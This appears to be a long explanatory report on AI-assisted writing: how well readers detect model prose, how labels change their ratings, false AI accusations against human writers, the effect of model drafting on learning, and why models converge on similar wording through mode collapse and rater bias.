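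A similarity score partly measures something different from what the writer judges. The sender decides whether an apology sounds enough like them to send, whatever its similarity score. But none of the 81 senders could tell from their own letter whether the group's apologies have grown more alike.

Researchers could test how firm participants' judgment is by returning after a month, showing each person unlabelled passages from their edited and unaided texts, and asking which sounded more like them. If people still saw no difference, the remaining traces of the model would matter less to them personally. If they disliked sentences they had once approved, their first verdict was probably influenced by having just finished the work.

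Baumler and colleagues suggest that software could point out the traces a writer has missed, but they worry that it might interfere with people's freedom to decide what it means to sound like themselves. Someone who likes the word "cherish" shouldn't have to give it up because a model often uses it too.

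## Whether readers can tell and whether it matters to them

Most people who edited a model's drafts of texts such as apologies and wedding vows thought the results sounded like them, but nobody ever received those texts. A friend reading an apology might have recognised the model's phrasing at once, or might have liked the letter until they learned that a model had helped write it. Researchers have tested whether readers recognise model prose, whether they like it in blind tests, without being told who or what wrote it, and whether they rate it lower once they know.

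### Who can tell

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine native English speakers to read short non-fiction articles and judge whether a person or a model wrote each one. Half the articles came from American publications such as National Geographic, and a model wrote the other half to match the titles of the human-written ones. Four of the nine readers didn't use AI for writing. On the first 60 articles, they correctly identified 57% of the machine-written ones but mislabeled 52% of the human ones, which is close to chance, though they rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. The other five regularly used models for work such as editing and copywriting. Without any training, they identified 93% of the machine-written articles and mislabeled 4% of the human ones.

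Those five went on to judge 300 articles in all, half of them by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro, including some that the researchers had reworked to avoid detection. The majority vote was wrong about only one article. Individually they were much less reliable. One caught just 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of its disguised ones, and another accused 30% of the human articles in one batch. On average, each was wrong about 9% of the time. If five people each misjudge 10% of articles, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three of them misjudge the same article is

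10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

A panel can be almost perfect at detecting AI text even if its members aren't, but someone reading an email has only their own judgment. Russell and colleagues found one very good reader first and then recruited four with similar backgrounds, so their study shows that some people have this skill, but not that most heavy users of AI do.

Ordinary readers also struggle to recognize the work of newer models, at least when the model has only edited the text. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemma 3, a small Google model, refine six posts from before 2020. Each of 214 LinkedIn users saw one original and three edited posts. They judged 49% of the posts correctly, and when they weren't sure, they tended to assume a person had written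 the post. Readers of research abstracts in *LLM or Human?* (2026) also did no better than chance at telling human, machine-edited and machine-written versions apart. They rarely said a model had written a whole abstract.

Other evidence is weaker or more mixed. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) concludes from 1,054 participants that people can't recognise machine-written news. But about 98% of its texts came from models, so only about 50 of the 2,318 judgments were of human texts, and none of the models was newer than GPT-4o. People seem to do better when nobody has tried to disguise the text. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of AI use by survey respondents, other checks also flagged 80% of the respondents whom human raters suspected of using AI.

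Machine-written and human texts still differ, even when readers can't tell them apart. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by people. Claude Fable 5.2, the best of the models they tested on a smaller sample, still missed about 19% of texts in which a model had written up or polished a person's ideas. So the LinkedIn readers had a harder task than Russell and colleagues' readers, as well as less practice.

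### What readers choose when they don't know

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with writers from leading American creative writing programmes. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of authors such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. The judges were 28 trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 other college-educated readers. For each pair of unlabelled passages, they chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style.

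In one version of the contest, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from instructions and examples. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT, meaning that they trained it further, on the complete works of each of 30 authors. They report the results as the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. If p is the share of choices that went to the AI, this amounts to

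odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

Each odds ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the AI passage, which makes preferences look stronger than they were. The trained writers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time, but the odds ratio of 0.13 looks like an eightfold preference for human writing. The table converts all the odds ratios to percentages.

| Share of choices that went to the AI passage | Prompted models | Fine-tuned ChatGPT |
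|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Other readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
| Other readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

The trained writers apparently disliked the clichés and other habits of prompted models, and stopped objecting when fine-tuning removed them. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) interviewed expert writers after such a contest. Preferring the AI passages had made these writers doubt their own taste, which the paper describes as an "identity crisis".

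The other readers hardly agreed with one another about quality, so the 57% is a slight tendency among people with very different tastes. The contest also favored the models, because short passages don't have to sustain a plot over a whole book and the human writers were imitating someone else instead of using their own voices. Few people use a model trained on one novelist's complete works for everyday writing such as email.

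A much larger but cruder test gave a similar result. According to SmarterX's *54% of Readers Preferred the Machine*, more than 86,000 people took a New York Times quiz in March 2026, and 54% preferred the AI passages. But the quiz had only five pairs of passages, so even with that many readers it can't show whether the result would hold for other pairs. Leddy (2026) points out in *AI or Humans?* that the AI also chose the human passages it was compared with, and that some of them weren't especially good.

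In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, the newsletter writer Read doubts that such quizzes measure taste. People want to prefer human writing, so they may guess which passage a person wrote and choose it. If they wrongly associate smooth prose with people, they will choose the machine's passage. Read cites a 2024 study in which readers correctly identified whether a person or AI wrote each poem only 46.6% of the time. That is worse than chance, so the readers had probably noticed a real difference but misinterpreted it.

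### The same text with another label

If Read's explanation were complete, readers should stop preferring AI writing when nobody mentions AI. Haverals and Martin (2025) give some reason to doubt this in *The human-authorship halo*. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a story about an argument on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 of them. Then 556 people compared the two versions and chose the one that better matched a style such as Cockney. Readers who saw the versions labeled only A and B, with no mention of AI, chose GPT-4's 55.3% of the time. Some may have suspected a machine anyway, but the quiz format can't have prompted that suspicion.

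Readers chose GPT-4's version 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct, and 61.5% of the time when the researchers swapped them so that it carried Queneau's name. The swap therefore raised GPT-4's share by 13.7 percentage points and changed which version readers chose more often. Queneau's fame may explain some of this effect. Haverals and Martin tested plainer labels only on AI models acting as judges, which had favoured the human label even more strongly than people did.

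Most of the evidence on labels comes from Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, who ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. Everyone read creative writing by ChatGPT, but only some believed AI had written or helped write it. This belief lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Describing the AI in more human terms didn't reliably reduce this effect, nor did calling the work a collaboration. The experiments ended in June 2024, so attitudes may have changed since.

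*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), a smaller experiment, found no reliable penalty. It analysed ratings from 254 people who each read one of two 200-word stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 4.72 when the label named a human author, 4.52 when it named Claude, and 4.37 when there was no label. This doesn't contradict the larger research, because the experiment was too small to detect a 6.2% penalty, which would have reduced 4.72 to about 4.43.

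The label had a much greater effect on how much work readers imagined. They typically guessed that the story had taken about 148 minutes to write when the label named a human author, and 6 minutes when it named Claude. Whatever the label, people who imagined more work tended to enjoy the story more. This fits the theory of costly signals, in which effort is evidence that someone cared. But people who enjoyed a story may also have assumed that it took longer. Not everyone took in the label, and the analysis excluded 43 of the 300 people recruited because they couldn't correctly say who it had named.

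Readers who rate a story lower because they think AI wrote it may still give up as much money or time to finish it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a story by GPT-4. Half were told that the author was Jason Brown, and the rest were told that it was ChatGPT. The second group rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower. To read the ending, people could give up part of a 50-cent bonus or spend up to six minutes typing out text. The two groups' average offers differed by 0.2 cents and about two seconds. About 37% of participants said they valued human writing more, but even they didn't offer significantly more for it.

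These were tiny sums, and people halfway through a story usually want to know how it ends. Someone who would give up 18 cents for the last page of a ChatGPT story might still refuse to buy a ChatGPT novel.

### The machine prose nobody notices

Readers can't learn from experience alone how reliably they recognise machine prose or how good it usually is, because they find out only about the texts they catch. Many are still sure that they can recognise it and that it is nearly always bad. Suppose someone reads 100 machine-written posts, 40 clumsy and 60 good, and recognises 36 of the clumsy ones but only 3 of the good ones. Because 92% of the posts they recognise are clumsy, they conclude that machines write badly, and they credit people with the other 57 good posts. If they also mistake a clumsy human post for a machine's, they become even more certain.

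Music listeners had the same problem with MP3s, which shrink a recording by discarding some of the sound. People who heard the damage in badly compressed files were sure they could always hear it. When they couldn't, they assumed the file was uncompressed, so their failures never weakened their confidence. A blind test solves this because someone else knows which files are compressed and counts the misses.

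Readers learn more from experience when they already know where a text came from. The best readers in Russell and colleagues' study worked on model drafts for a living, so they had seen thousands of examples they knew came from a model. That may be why they knew which words models overuse, while the inexperienced readers suspected any unusual word. A reader who has seen only bad model texts may still give good advice, since the people who posted those texts evidently didn't notice a problem.

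Calling a book AI-generated can also be a way to complain about its quality. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) studied 863 reviews that gave Amazon bestsellers three stars or fewer and found that 4.4% suspected AI. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI and 5.7% for gardening books. Some reviewers had evidence, such as leftover chatbot replies or an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" loosely for any shallow or formulaic book. Dibia didn't look for suspicion among satisfied readers, who may have had no reason to wonder who wrote a book they liked.

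### People who already wrote that way

A careless accusation of using AI can harm a writer professionally, with no consequence for the reader who makes it. Marcus Olang's *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT* (2025) describes a proposal that took days to write. The reply praised it but asked for a rewrite with "a more human touch" because it sounded like ChatGPT.

Olang traces the style to Kenya's primary school leaving exam, in which a 40-minute composition could help decide which secondary school a child attended. Pupils learned to open with a proverb, link every paragraph to the next, and replace "walked" with "strode purposefully". The formal English they studied came from colonial administrators and missionaries, and remained a mark of education after independence. Olang argues that ChatGPT writes like a Kenyan with top marks because it learned from the same kind of formal writing.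 This is probably only part of the explanation, since preference tuning also shapes a model's default style, but people who write this way can be accused of using AI whatever the cause of the resemblance.

Writers like Olang are most at risk of false accusations from inexperienced readers. The four in Russell and colleagues' study suspected any text with a neutral tone or the kind of fancy vocabulary that Olang's teachers rewarded. If 20 of 100 job applicants had a model write their letters, a reader with that group's error rates would accuse about 11 of them and about 41 of the 80 who wrote their own, so nearly four in five accusations would be false. A reader with the experienced group's error rates would accuse about 19 who used a model and about 3 who didn't.

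Olang also blames detection software, which has often flagged people writing in a second language. The best programs now make far fewer mistakes. Pangram's latest version flagged none of the 9,687 human texts that Desai and colleagues used to count false alarms, although the rate for one group of writers could still be higher than the average. But whoever answered Olang's proposal seems to have relied on their own judgment of the writing.

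Public accusations can do more damage. In May 2026 the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir won the Caribbean round of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, and people soon disputed whether he had written his story (Global Voices, *The serpent in the code*, 2026). According to Desai and colleagues, Granta, the magazine that published the story, investigated only by asking Claude, and many people mocked the inquiry. The charge of misconduct failed, and Nazir later won the overall prize.

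Pan African Review's *AI learned from human writers. Now human writers are on trial* reports that a book by an author named Falade attracted an offer of more than $2 million before his agents withdrew the book, saying they could no longer confirm how he had developed it. Falade denies using AI and says that racial bias shaped the response. People outside the dispute can't tell whether the accusation is justified, but the case suggests that authors may need to keep their early drafts.

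### When a lower rating is a mistake

Haverals and Martin call the effect of their labels a bias, which is fair for their task. Whether a passage sounds Cockney depends on the words, so a reader who changes their answer after seeing GPT-4's name has made a mistake. But "bias" doesn't fit every case. An apology is also meant to show thought, so a woman who thinks less of her brother's apology after learning that he sent the output of a one-line prompt isn't misjudging the prose.

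Blind tests can therefore show whether particular readers find a model's prose good enough, and label experiments can measure how much those readers' trust depends on who they think wrote it. Neither method can settle whether origin ought to matter, which is the claim of the testimony argument. A supporter of that argument can accept that readers enjoy the fine-tuned passages and seldom detect them, while a critic can accept that labels lower ratings but call this a prejudice people will outgrow.

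Experiments can still test whether readers' trust is warranted. Joos and colleagues' participants found the edited posts as trustworthy as the originals on average, but one prompt told the model to add an idea that wasn't in the post, and readers rated those edited posts as more trustworthy and more transparent. On LinkedIn, where a post carries its author's real name, they would have been trusting that person because of something a model had made up.

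## What happens to the writer's thinking when a model drafts

If people learn by writing, someone who has a model write a draft should know less about the subject afterwards than if they had written it themselves, even if the text looks good and readers trust it. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction since 2023, but their results are hard to judge without knowing how much people learn from writing unaided.

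### Learning from writing without a model

Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay combined 56 experiments with school pupils in *The effects of writing on learning in science, social studies, and mathematics* (2020). In each experiment, some pupils wrote about the material as part of their lessons, while the comparison pupils spent less time on such writing or did none. Writing improved learning by 0.30 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a normal curve, that puts the average pupil who wrote ahead of about 62% of the comparison pupils.

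The benefit hardly varied with subject or age. The table's figures come from Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through Writing* (2023), a summary for teachers. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, a range of values for the average that fit the data reasonably well.

| Experiments | Number | Average benefit | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 26 | 0.31 | 0.16 to 0.48 |
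| Social studies | 8 | 0.31 | 0.10 to 0.52 |
| Mathematics | 21 | 0.32 | 0.16 to 0.48 |
| Elementary school | 19 | 0.29 | 0.18 to 0.40 |
| High school | 18 | 0.30 | 0.06 to 0.54 |
| Pupils wrote arguments | 7 | 0.42 | 0.17 to 0.67 |

The intervals show how uncertain each average is, and the results of single experiments can vary more widely. The education writer Wexler, in *The Writing Effect*, warns that "the data can go both ways". Graham and colleagues found no features of the writing tasks, teaching or tests that explained the differences. The apparent advantage of writing arguments is uncertain, because only seven experiments tested it and its interval overlaps all the others.

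These results come from children, and they compare writing with less writing, not with a model's draft. They still suggest how large an effect to look for. If a model's draft removed the whole benefit of writing, and working with the draft put nothing in its place, the loss would be about 0.3 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, an experiment needs about this many people in each of two groups:

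n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Reliably detecting a difference of 0.3 takes about 175 people per group, or somewhat fewer if researchers also test everyone beforehand. The largest group in any of the experiments below had 52, so an experiment that found no difference in learning may have been too small to detect one.

### Students who couldn't quote their own essays

The best-known experiment is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). Over four months, 54 people from universities around Boston each wrote three 20-minute essays on questions such as whether we should always think before we speak. Eighteen used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, as their only source of information, 18 used Google without its AI answers, and 18 had no tools.

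Minutes after writing their first essay, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from it, and none quoted it correctly. By the third session, only six still failed to quote correctly, while nearly everyone in the other two groups could do so by the second. The ChatGPT users' improvement doesn't fit well with the study's subtitle, which refers to an "accumulation of cognitive debt", although by then they had reason to expect to be asked for a quotation.

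The participants also wore caps fitted with electrodes while they wrote. The researchers measured connectivity, the statistical link between the signals at different electrodes. It was strongest in people without tools, weaker in Google users and weakest in ChatGPT users. But Kosmyna says in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that more connectivity isn't necessarily better. It can mean someone is deeply engaged, but it can also mean they are thinking inefficiently or struggling to cope.

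Eighteen participants came back for a fourth session and swapped conditions, writing on a topic they had already covered. When former ChatGPT users wrote unaided, their connectivity rose, but not to the level of people who had worked without tools from the start. That shortfall is the main evidence for a lasting effect. But connectivity also rose in people who switched from writing unaided to using ChatGPT. The neuroscientist Adam Green told Scientific American that this was the opposite of what one might expect. He added that returning to an old topic may make different demands on the brain from starting a new one.

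Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that the experiment needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also couldn't tell how Kosmyna and colleagues had chosen which pairs of electrodes to test, or whether that team had properly corrected for running up to 1,000 analyses. Without correction, about 50 of 1,000 tests would pass the 5% threshold even if no pair differed between groups. Kosmyna and colleagues counted a connection only when it was stronger in one group than in another, so a low count doesn't mean that a group's brains were less active overall. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT users had more of these connections than the people without tools.

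The quoting results are even weaker evidence about thinking. Someone can understand an argument without remembering a sentence of it, and a model's sentences may be more complicated and so harder to memorise. The interviewers also asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a better test, but Stanković and colleagues note that the paper doesn't report the results. The paper also gives two contradictory accounts of who quoted more accurately in the fourth session. And Google users could quote as well as people with no tools, so the results don't show that memory steadily worsens as people get more outside help.

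ChatGPT users also felt less ownership of their essays, but they may have judged correctly how much they had written. Evangelista (2026), in *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?*, argues that both technical flaws and a mistaken theory of knowledge weaken the study's conclusions.

Kosmyna says the experiment didn't show "dumbness in the brain" and can't show what habitual use does. The project page for *Your Brain on ChatGPT* adds that the researchers didn't separate finding ideas from writing them up, so it's unclear whether a person who brings their own ideas and delegates only the wording would lose as much. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that people remember little of the wording of an essay they wrote with ChatGPT, but much less evidence about whether they understood the subject.

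### Better essays without more knowledge

Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, tested knowledge directly. In the summer of 2023, 117 university students, all writing in their second language, spent two hours reading about AI and two approaches to teaching and writing an essay on education in 2035. They then had an hour to revise it. Thirty had no help, 35 could ask GPT-4, 25 could chat with an expert in academic writing, and 27 had software that commented on matters such as grammar and originality. The researchers had set up GPT-4 to give advice but not write the essay.

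The GPT-4 group improved their essays by about two points more than each of the other groups, including the students who had a human expert. But on final tests taken within a day, the groups did about equally well, both on ten questions about AI in education that they had also answered before the task and on ten new questions about AI in healthcare.

Part of the explanation may be that all the students knew the marking criteria. The researchers saw some of them paste in GPT-4's example sentences to meet those criteria, which could raise an essay's score without teaching its author anything. Students who had help from another person didn't gain measurably more knowledge either, so the result isn't specific to AI.

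The GPT-4 group didn't learn measurably less than the other groups, although the experiment is often cited as evidence that AI harms learning. With about 30 students in each group, the researchers would usually have detected a difference only if it was at least 0.7 standard deviations, over twice the benefit that Graham and colleagues found for writing, so they could easily have missed a real loss. More importantly, every student had already spent two hours reading and drafting alone. If drafting produces the understanding, the groups should have known about the same amount.

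The evidence for "metacognitive laziness", or students leaving the planning and checking of their work to AI, is also mixed. The software recorded that GPT-4 users kept going back to the chatbot as they revised. It also recorded that they read less of the source material than students without help, but so did students with the human expert. GPT-4 users looked at the instructions and marking criteria more often than students without help, and planned and monitored their work about as much. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no established measure of metacognitive laziness.

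### Drafting first and consulting afterwards

If the order matters, people who draft before consulting a model should do better than people who consult it first. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* with 393 adults in the United States. Each participant played a city councillor deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had polluted if the city dropped its lawsuits. They had seven documents, including a leaked cost estimate, a campaign leaflet and an interview with the company's founder, and had to write an essay justifying their decision.

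Some people had 30 minutes and others had 10. Within each group, the researchers randomly gave people a GPT-4o chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, the whole time or not at all. The chatbot already had all seven documents. Afterwards, participants summarised as many documents as they could from memory, earning one point for each correct summary and half a point for each partly correct one. They also judged whether eight statements about the facts were right. The essay score mainly counted valid arguments, with extra points for citing documents and judging how trustworthy they were. The table gives the averages for people with 30 minutes.

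| Access to the chatbot | Documents recalled, out of 7 | Essay score | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.99 | 5.76 | 57.9% |
| Last 10 minutes | 2.56 | 5.77 | 55.4% |
| First 10 minutes | 2.23 | 4.51 | 54.6% |
| All 30 minutes | 2.03 | 4.71 | 59.4% |

People who had the chatbot throughout remembered about one fewer document than people who never had it, a statistically significant difference. People with early access also remembered fewer, but that difference was significant only at the 10% level. People with late access fell in between and didn't differ significantly from any other group. Understanding of the facts didn't depend on the chatbot, and people with constant access scored slightly highest.

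The fairest test of order compares early with late access, because both groups had ten minutes with the chatbot and twenty without. Late users recalled 0.33 more documents. The standard error of that difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance from one experiment to another, is about

√(0.23² + 0.22²) ≈ 0.32

A difference barely larger than its standard error is weak evidence. The essays give stronger evidence in the same direction. Late users scored 1.26 points higher on them, but this difference wasn't significant either after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

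People's behaviour during the task makes the pattern more believable. While writing, people without the chatbot opened an average of 3.63 documents, and people who had it throughout opened 2.42. Extra time also helped people much more if they started without the chatbot. With late access, those given 30 minutes made 1.8 more arguments that the chatbot hadn't supplied than those given 10. With early access the increase was only 0.28, even though those given 30 minutes spent the last twenty without the chatbot. Few people copied its text, and many asked it only to check or summarise something. Zhi and colleagues suspect its answers set people's first impressions of which documents and arguments mattered.

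Late access also made essays less one-sided than having no chatbot, with about as many arguments. Eight people who had argued only against the company's offer added about two arguments for it each, all of which had also appeared in the chatbot's answers. One asked the chatbot whether the city should accept, then added that accepting would bring immediate financial relief and end the dispute. But the researchers measured one-sidedness as the difference between the number of arguments for and against the offer, so a person could improve their score by adding the chatbot's points without weighing them against their own.

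The advantage of starting alone disappeared when people had only ten minutes. Essays then averaged 3.80 points with early access to the chatbot, 3.49 with constant access, 2.75 with none and 1.86 with late access. People in every group recalled about two documents, so those who started with the chatbot wrote better essays with no clear loss of recall.

Drafting first and consulting a model afterwards is therefore a sensible default for someone with enough time, though the experiment doesn't prove that it protects memory. The woman who wrote to her council about the bus stop would write her own reason first, then ask a model what she had overlooked. Zhi and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments that support using a model later. In one, students learned more mathematics from a model's explanations if they had tried the problems first. In the other, people who used a model throughout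 a creative writing task came up with ideas that were less original than those of people who used it only in the second half.

These results may have as much to do with reading as with writing. People whose chatbot already had the documents could skip some of them, and so would have nothing from those documents to remember. To isolate the effect of writing, researchers would have to make everyone read the same material before some wrote a draft and others received one.

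### A pilot on limited access

Limiting how much people can ask the model is another way to keep them involved. Christenson, de Langis and colleagues tried this in a small pilot, *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026). They asked 24 American students to write at least 300 words on whether college students should study what interests them or what leads to jobs. Eight had no AI, eight could send Gemini 2.5 Flash up to three prompts, and eight could send as many as they liked. For the three-prompt group, the model also kept its answers under 100 words and gave general guidance.

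Five of the eight students with limited access said they would submit the essay as their own independent work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three students about 31% of the time. Limited access also combined a cap on prompts with an instruction to give only guidance, so a larger experiment would need to test the two separately.

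Students with unlimited AI access took the longest, averaging 30.4 minutes, compared with 27.8 for those with limited access and 22.5 for those with none. Two university writing consultants gave all three groups similar marks. Most students in both AI groups started the essay themselves before asking for help, which may be why the essays differed so little. The pilot measured how students felt about their essays, but not what they remembered or learned.

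### Memory, understanding and later skill

These experiments don't all measure thinking, though people often cite them as if they did. A person can forget an essay's wording and still understand its subject, or understand the subject without becoming a better writer. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) similarly separates doing a task well with AI from lasting gains in knowledge and skill.

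| Outcome | Test | When | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the text | Quoting one's own essay (Kosmyna and colleagues) | Minutes after writing | GPT-4o |
| Memory of the sources | Summarising seven documents (Zhi and colleagues) | Same session | GPT-4o |
| Understanding | Questions on the subject and a related one (Fan and colleagues) | Within a day | GPT-4 |
| Understanding | Judging eight factual statements (Zhi and colleagues) | Same session | GPT-4o |
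| Skill at later writing | An unaided essay on a familiar topic (Kosmyna and colleagues) | After three sessions with ChatGPT, within four months | GPT-4o |

The evidence of harm is strongest for memory, but it covers only minutes. The two tests of understanding showed no loss, but they used short questions with fixed answers. Neither required people to defend their argument against a new objection, as the philosopher Joe Cruz's oral exams did.

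Researchers have measured later writing skill less than other outcomes, though it matters most to schools. A model could weaken that skill by taking away practice, or improve it by showing people good examples, as the Roman teachers of imitation hoped to do. Zhi and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Lira and others whose title includes the claim that AI assistance "can enhance rather than hinder skill development". Kosmyna and colleagues' fourth session can't settle the question, because few people took part and they were returning to topics they had already written about.

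The longest record covers tutoring rather than writing. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could solve for them, and they did worse on later supervised questions, with lasting effects. A similar loss seems possible in writing, but solving a set problem and composing an argument are different skills.

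Surveys of students can't fill the gap. In Hossain's *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026), only 4.5% of 382 undergraduates fell into the "dependent" group, whose members let AI take over their thinking. But the figure relies on self-reports. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings of their own critical thinking barely changed when they had access to the chatbot, even though their recall changed. Hossain also found that the most careful users got the lowest scores for writing outcomes, and attributes this to survey questions that ask how much AI has helped. A student who uses AI sparingly will score badly on such questions, however well they write.

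The models in these experiments are all old now. A newer one might write drafts so good that users see no reason to question them, or it might be better at asking questions that expose weak arguments. None of the experiments included people who talked an idea through with someone before a model wrote it up, so they don't show whether Cruz is right about conversation.

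## Whether the sameness can be changed by design

A student who drafts an essay alone before consulting an assistant may keep more of their own reasoning, but the assistant's edits will still tend to make the prose more like its default style. Developers could train the assistant to write differently, and users can ask it for another style. How well either approach works depends partly on why the default is so narrow.

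### Where the default comes from

Learning to predict text doesn't by itself make a model repetitive. Suppose 60% of letters about a dangerous road say "cross the road" and 40% say "get across the road". A model that has learned this pattern perfectly will use the first phrase 60% of the time. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, prove a general version of this. They say that two independent answers to the same prompt collide if they are identical, and show that

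|people's collision rate − model's collision rate| ≤ √(KL divergence)

The KL divergence measures how much the model's probabilities differ from people's, and is 0 when they match. A model that predicts people well enough must therefore repeat itself about as often as people repeat one another.

Even so, its style would be impersonal. Trott points out that a language model has probably been trained on more ways of writing than any one person has encountered. But without further information, it can't identify which of them belongs to the woman writing about the bus stop, so it gives her a phrase that could be in anybody's letter.

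Later training makes common answers even more common, a change researchers call mode collapse. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured it in Tulu 3, a family of models with a separate version for each stage of training. They had the models continue poems and scored the variety of the results, with a maximum of 100%. The original model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after the model learned from example answers and to 10.8% after preference tuning, so the example answers removed more variety than preference tuning did.

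Skobelev and colleagues cite research in which some families of models lost most of their variety while learning from examples and others during preference tuning. Padmakumar and He's finding that essays converged only with a preference-tuned model therefore doesn't settle which stage causes the loss of variety.

Trott retells an extreme case from OpenAI's early days. Researchers accidentally overtrained a model to score highly on a program that rated how positive its text was. Whatever the prompt, the model ended up writing about a wedding party.

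Shared training data may explain why models from different companies resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that attributes sameness to narrow training data, training on machine-written text, and preference tuning, but it does not try to separate these causes.

### A bonus for familiar wording

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the people who rate answers. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters judge text this way, training a model on their ratings also trains it to be typical, even if the training works perfectly.

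Let p be the probability that the original model gives a certain answer. The theory treats a rater's score as

score = quality + a × log p

where a is the strength of the preference for familiar text. Preference tuning looks for the probabilities that earn the highest average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If b is the strength of that penalty, the best solution multiplies each p by e^(score/b). Putting the rater's score into this expression gives

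tuned probability ∝ p^(1 + a/b) × e^(quality/b)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. When two answers are equally good, the quality term is the same for both and cancels, leaving p raised to the power 1 + a/b.

If a is twice b, the exponent is 3. For the phrases with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the cubes are 0.216 and 0.064, which add up to 0.280. The more common phrase now has a probability of 0.216 divided by 0.280, or about 0.77.

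| Exponent | Share of answers with the commoner phrase | Chance that two users get the same phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bonus) | 60% | 52% |
| 2 | 69% | 57% |
| 3 | 77% | 65% |
| 10 | 98% | 97% |

Raters can still choose a rarer phrase if they think it is sufficiently better. But in letters and stories, many phrases are about equally good, so a slight preference for the familiar one repeatedly decides the choice.

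Zhang and colleagues looked for this preference in 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters found the more typical answer more helpful, with an estimated a of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the model used to measure typicality. This supports the theory, but equally correct answers may differ in other ways. A familiar sentence is often easier to read, and a rater who prefers it for that reason isn't necessarily biased, though the loss of variety would be the same.

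The programs that stand in for human raters during training may add to the sameness. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. The programs' scores matched the human ratings less closely when people thought the answers were about equally good. A program may therefore score one answer well above another that people consider about as good, and the model will learn to prefer the higher-scoring one.

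### Similar answers from different companies

A writer who dislikes one assistant's habits can switch to another. This can change the surface style of the prose, since Freeburg found that some companies' models use many em dashes and others use none, but it may change the ideas much less.

*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) mainly compared people with seven chatbots, each from a different company. In one test, each person or model listed uses for objects such as a fork or a pair of trousers. On a scale where 0 means identical, the average distance between two people's lists was 0.738, and between two models' lists 0.459. The models' lists were still more alike than people's when the researchers counted only one-word answers, so shared phrasing can't explain the result. Five models from Meta's Llama family were barely more alike than models from unrelated companies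 (0.441 against 0.445). The study tested models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 on lists of uses, so its results may not apply to newer models or to essays.

Jiang and colleagues gave real user requests to 25 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They then picked out the 50 most similar answers to each request. These came from about eight different models on average, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own manner. In the best-known example, the models were asked for a metaphor about time and mostly replied that time is a river or, less often, a weaver.

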